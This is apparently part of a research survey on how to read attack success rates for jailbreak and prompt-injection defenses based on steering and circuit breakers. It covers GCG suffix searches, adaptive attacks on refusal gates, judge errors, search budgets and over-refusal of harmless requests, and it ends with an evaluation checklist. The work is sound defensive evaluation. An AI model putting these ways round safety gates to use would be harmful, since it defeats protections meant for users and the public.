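The attack with the most access had the lowest success rate, 2.9%. Someone with the weights could also have sent the human testers' messages, so a white-box attacker can achieve at least the testers' 51.7%.

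Part of the reason is that GCG restricts what attackers can write, even when they have white-box access. Its suffix can't rename the subject, spread a request over several messages or give the model a reason to help. GCG optimizes for an agreeable opening, which is of limited use against circuit breakers because they act after a harmful answer begins. A conversation that changes how the model represents the whole answer can avoid triggering them.

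Gradient attacks sometimes do about as well as text-only attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the gradient attack reached 96% success against RPO, one of the three prompt-based defenses, and reinforcement learning reached 98%. Gradients are also very effective on models that accept images, as the adaptive attack on ASTRA showed. The text-only results matter most for language models without image input, where token searches are slow and often fail.

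A useful test of refusal steering would run an automated multi-turn attacker, with a fixed query budget, against three versions of the same model: unsteered, always steered, and steered only when a gate triggers. The evaluator would record the number of queries before each success and the gate's score at every turn. If the score stayed in the harmless range throughout the successful conversations, a more sensitive gate would not help much, and the developer would have to check the model's answers as well as the user's messages.

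## How should a reported attack success rate be read?

Published tests of circuit breakers report attack success rates (ASRs) from 2.9% to 100%. Most of that range comes from differences in attack strength. But the same attack on the same defense can also produce quite different figures, depending on which requests the evaluator counts, how they judge the answers and when they stop searching.

### Which requests count

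JB-GCG, the attack that kept JBShield's toxic score low, had an ASR of 53.4% in the best of its five main configurations. In that run, the search produced a suffix for 88 of 100 harmful requests, and 47 of those suffixes got a harmful answer past the gate. That is 53.4% of the suffixes but 47% of the requests. The threat model in *Revisiting JBShield* defines ASR as a share of requests, but its experiments use the share of suffixes.

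The search continued until the prompt passed the gate and the model stopped refusing, or until the rounds ran out. The 12 missing suffixes were therefore presumably failed attacks, and leaving them out makes the attack look stronger. Across the five configurations, ASR averages 46.2% when calculated over suffixes and about 43% when calculated over requests. On HarmBench, the best configuration leads the next best by 6.6 points over suffixes and by 2 points over requests.

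The choice of denominator makes little difference here because most searches finished. If a search finished for only 10 of 100 requests and 8 of those succeeded, an evaluator could report 80% or 8%. Mixed denominators can also distort comparisons. The 7% ASR against RTV, the replacement defense, appears to count all 100 requests, while the earlier 53.4% counts only finished searches. The paper's 7.6-fold reduction therefore appears to mix denominators. Counting all requests for both rates gives a 6.7-fold reduction.

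It is sometimes right to leave requests out of the attack success rate. Russinovich, testing CounterSteer against prompt injection, counts only cases in which the model acts on the user's task when there is no attack, because an attack can't hijack an agent that does nothing. The evaluator should choose such a rule before seeing the defended results and apply it to every defense.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful

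Akar used two methods to score Gemma 2 2B's answers to 22 harmful requests. The requests had suffixes that imitated an anti-refusal vector. A check for refusal phrases counted 20 successes (90.9%), while the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognize harmful answers, counted 6 (27.3%).

The choice of judge also changes the measured gap between two attacks. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 8 of the same requests by the phrase check, 12 fewer than Akar's method, and on 3 by the classifier, 3 fewer than Akar's method. When Akar ran the classifier on the published outputs of an earlier method, the success rates were substantially lower than that method's paper had reported.

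Strict classifiers make mistakes too. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) used the same HarmBench classifier to filter a model's answers to SQuAD, a reading comprehension test with ordinary questions, and the classifier rejected 64.3% of the answers as harmful. These short factual answers look nothing like the text the classifier was built to classify, so its error rate on jailbreaks is probably much lower, but its labels should not be treated as ground truth.

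Kim and colleagues also show that a defense can get a perfect score by using the benchmark's own judge. On a toxicity benchmark, five models gave toxic replies 32% to 92% of the time. When they blocked every reply that the benchmark's scoring tool rated toxic, the rate fell to zero for all five models, with no loss on SQuAD. This filter is useful if the tool rates toxicity accurately, but the zero isn't evidence that it does. A developer who uses a judge to choose a steering strength or a gate threshold has a milder version of this problem, and should report results from a different judge.

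Some papers grade each answer instead of marking it as a success or failure. The abstract of *Steering Beyond the Support* reports attack success rates mostly below 5%, but the figures are average StrongReject scores, which give partial credit for vague or incomplete answers. An average of 12.5% over 200 answers could mean 25 fully harmful answers or 50 that each scored half, which are different outcomes for a service.

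### How much could be chance

In the adaptive test of JRS-Rem, which removes a jailbreak direction from a vision-language model, an image patch made without the defense succeeded on 12 of 100 requests. The best patch made with knowledge of the defense succeeded on 14. A confidence interval shows how much such a figure could vary if the evaluator drew a new sample of similar requests. For a success rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ requests, the Wilson interval, which Russinovich also uses, is

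$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. It runs from about 7% to 20% for the 12 successes and from about 9% to 22% for the 14. The data can't show which patch is better. To detect a true difference between 12% and 14% four times out of five, an evaluator would need about 4,400 requests for each attack.

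Since both patches were tested on the same requests, an evaluator can also compare them using only the requests where one patch worked and the other didn't. This test is usually more sensitive, but it can't show that a difference of two successes is more than chance. In the most favorable case, the informed patch worked on two requests where the other failed, and the reverse never happened. If the patches were equally effective, two such requests would still both favor the same patch half the time.

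Large differences between success rates remain after accounting for sampling error. The interval for JB-GCG's 47 successes in 100 against JBShield runs from about 38% to 57%, and the interval for the 7 successes against RTV runs from about 3% to 14%. A reported rate of zero also needs an interval. Russinovich reports no successful hijacking in 141 agent tasks of the kind CounterSteer is meant to protect, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7%.

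Running the same test twice can give different results. Russinovich set his models to always choose the most likely token, which should make them repeatable, but runs still differed. His undefended baselines on one set of agent tasks ranged from 43.2% to 48.9%, so he compares each defense with a baseline from its own batch. A five-point improvement over a baseline from last month might come from this variation rather than from the defense.

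These intervals don't measure how good the attack was. When Russinovich replayed old contest attacks on CounterSteer, none worked in 2,052 episodes, which puts the upper end of the interval below 0.2%. More episodes would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't show how well CounterSteer resists an attacker who knows about it.

### One try or many

Real attackers can try more than once. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$, so an attack that works 10% of the time on a single try works 88% of the time given 20. The same defense could therefore look strong in a paper that reports single tries and nearly useless in one that reports the best of 20.

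In practice, tries are not independent, mainly because some requests are much harder than others. The hypothetical groups below all have an ASR of 10% on a single try.

| How the requests differ | ASR after 1 try | ASR after 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every try succeeds 10% of the time | 10% | 88% |
| Tries succeed 20% of the time on half the requests, never on the rest | 10% | 49% |
| Tries always succeed on a tenth of the requests, never on the rest | 10% | 10% |

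The single-try rate can't distinguish these groups, and only the first fits the formula. Russinovich's 24-wording search for parameter manipulation falls somewhere in between. In the 13 cases it broke, about 42% of attempts worked, and in the other five none did.

The formula can also underestimate the attacker's success. It assumes every try is equally likely to work, but an attacker who reads the replies can improve the next prompt. It can overestimate success when the attacker resends an identical prompt to a model that always picks the likeliest token, because the model will usually give the same refusal. The only reliable approach is to run the attack repeatedly and report the share of requests broken after 1, 10, 100 and more tries.

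More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless replies as harmful. If the attacker collects 20 replies per request and one harmful label counts as success, about a third of the requests will look like successful attacks even if the model never gives a harmful answer, because $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$. If the search also uses the judge's score to choose which prompts to develop, it will tend to favor prompts whose replies the judge wrongly labels as harmful. Nasr and colleagues found such cases and checked all their successful attacks by hand.

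### How long the search ran

Kim and colleagues' main experiment shows how much a short search for attacks can miss. To avoid disputes about what counts as harmful, they defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". Checking for the word leaves no room for judging errors, so any unsafe output is a failure of the defense. The models are from 2023 and the experiments from 2024, but the lesson about search budgets doesn't depend on the models.

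Three 7-billion-parameter chat models were trained to avoid the word "purple" when answering questions that invite it, such as what color red and blue make. On 285 test questions, all three avoided the word every time. GCG then found suffixes that made the models start their answers with "Purple". With these suffixes added, none of the models avoided the word more than 3.5% of the time.

Next, the team trained the models further on questions with such suffixes attached. The new versions blocked every suffix in a fresh set that the team had made for the earlier versions, so a defense-unaware test would have given a defense success rate of 100%. Fresh searches against the new versions brought it down to between 0% and 8.7%. On one of the models, a fine-tuned Llama, the searches needed much more text and time at each stage:

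| Version of the model | Tokens in the suffix | Search steps | Share of questions defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 100 | — |
| Trained to avoid the word | At least 100 | More than 500 | At most 3.5% |
| Also trained on suffixes | 300 | 2,300 | 8.7% |

A team that stopped at GCG's usual settings of 20 tokens and 500 steps could have published either defense as a success. The latent defenses in earlier sections were tested with short searches by this standard, 200 steps for *AlphaSteer* and up to 600 for JBShield and RTV. JBShield was broken well within that limit, so its result would only get worse with a longer search. *AlphaSteer*'s 95.5% defense success rate and RTV's 93% were measured after short searches, and longer ones might lower both.

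Step counts are only a rough guide to effort. The purple suffixes had to work on many questions at once, which is harder than breaking one request. The number of candidates tested per step also varies. Nasr and colleagues note that standard GCG runs the model 512 times per step, or 256,000 times to optimize a 20-token suffix. Reporting the total number of model runs would make searches easier to compare.

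Nasr and colleagues go further and assume an attacker with a large amount of compute. They argue that a defense has no real computational security if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. This is the right standard for a claim of robustness, but the effort an attack takes still matters to a hosted service that can limit queries and close accounts. A developer can cover both cases by reporting the ASR at several attack budgets.

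A cap on the length of the model's replies can also lower the ASR. An outcome checker records a failure both when the model refuses and when it is cut off during an attack that would have worked. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they act, and the test software that Russinovich used originally stopped them after 768 tokens per turn. He raised the limit to 4,096 or 8,192 and still treats his agent ASRs as lower bounds.

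### What else the defense refuses

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so an ASR means little without the rate at which the same model, with the same settings, refuses harmless requests. *Steering Beyond the Support* reports both for Mistral-7B. The harm score below is the average StrongReject score over six attack families, and the borderline questions come from OR-Bench. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the score the undefended model would get if it refused all prompts at random at the borderline refusal rate.

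| Defense | Harm score | Borderline harmless questions refused | Harm score from refusing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 1.7% | — |
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 83.3% | 10.0% |
| ROSI, which writes one safety vector into the weights | 8.5% | 35.7% | 38.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.7% | 32.3% | 40.4% |
| *AlphaSteer* | 5.9% | 25.6% | 44.4% |
| Learned steering field | 5.3% | 20.7% | 47.4% |

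Circuit breakers and the steering field score equally well on harm, but circuit breakers refused four times as many borderline questions. The harm score for circuit breakers is not much lower than random refusal at that rate would achieve. The steering methods do much better than random refusal, which suggests that they distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The comparison puts circuit breakers at a disadvantage, since OR-Bench consists of questions that a cautious model is most likely to refuse wrongly. On general tests of knowledge and math, the circuit-breaker model scored within about a point of the original. The comparison may also favor the steering field, because the team trained it on 500 OR-Bench questions. The paper's utility score is average test accuracy minus the refusal rate, which gives circuit breakers −26.0 and the field 36.6. This score counts a refused borderline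 question as being as bad as a wrong answer on a math test, and not every service would agree. Separate figures for accuracy and refusals let each operator decide how to weigh them.

Agents can refuse by doing nothing, which lowers the attack success rate (ASR). In Russinovich's comparison on gpt-oss-20b, a filter that removed tools from the agent cut attack success to zero, but the agent completed only 10.9% as many ordinary tasks as it did without the filter. He rejects a low ASR obtained this way and requires that a defended model fail to act no more often than the undefended model does when nobody is attacking it.

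Measured usefulness depends on the judge as much as measured harm does. On one set of tasks, GLM-4.5-Air with CounterSteer kept 94.2% of its usefulness when Russinovich checked the structured parts of its tool calls for exact matches. It kept only 26.9% when a language-model judge also considered the quality of the text it wrote. That loss could be acceptable for an agent that files records, but might not be for one that writes summaries for people.

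### What a credible evaluation of steering reports

Nasr and colleagues observe that testing can't prove a defense robust. At best, it can show that a serious attempt to break the defense failed. The following items, in order, would let a reader judge how serious an attempt on a steering defense was.

1. What the attacker knew and could do, including access to the vector, its strength, any threshold, gradients and token probabilities. A low ASR otherwise has two explanations, a strong defense or an ignorant attacker. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving even human testers the details of the defense.
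2. Attacks that run through the steering step, on the system as users will meet it. Kim and colleagues showed why with a defense that put four example refusals before each question. On one model it blocked every suffix they had made without the examples in place, and 6.7% of attempts after they searched again with the examples included.
3. An objective aimed at the gate, if there is one. Ordinary GCG rewards only an agreeable opening and never learns that the gate exists. In Derya and Sunar's own trials, it found no suffixes that evaded JBShield, unlike their searches aimed at the toxic score. For defenses that compute the edit from the input, the equivalent objective rewards a small edit.
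4. A check without gradients, such as repeated rewriting by a language model. Thresholds can hide the way past a defense from a gradient search. Gradient searches over text are also unreliable in general, and Nasr and colleagues usually recommend working with text directly. If the check beats the gradient attack, the higher figure is the one to report.
5. Budgets that rise until the success curve flattens, with the ASR at each one. A single budget gives a single point, and the purple suffixes show how far the next one can be. A flat curve still describes only one search, so the evaluator should also restart it from different suffixes.
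6. Several judges, along with a sample of answers that people have read. At least one judge should have played no part in building the defense or guiding the attack. If the judges disagree widely, the paper should give the range instead of choosing a favorite.
7. Refusals of harmless requests at exactly the steering strength and threshold that produced the ASR. Some of the requests should be ordinary and some should touch on sensitive subjects, because a defense can handle recipes well and still refuse most questions about medicine. Scores on general tests belong here too, since a model can keep answering while it gets worse at the work.
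8. Results from testers outside the team. Designers know their defense best and should try to break it by hand, but they have usually already fixed the weaknesses they can think of. Meta SecAlign, a defense that trains a model to ignore planted instructions, had a reported ASR of 2% on a benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% when Nasr and colleagues ran their search. The designers can make such tests cheap by releasing the code, the vector and a version that people can chat with.
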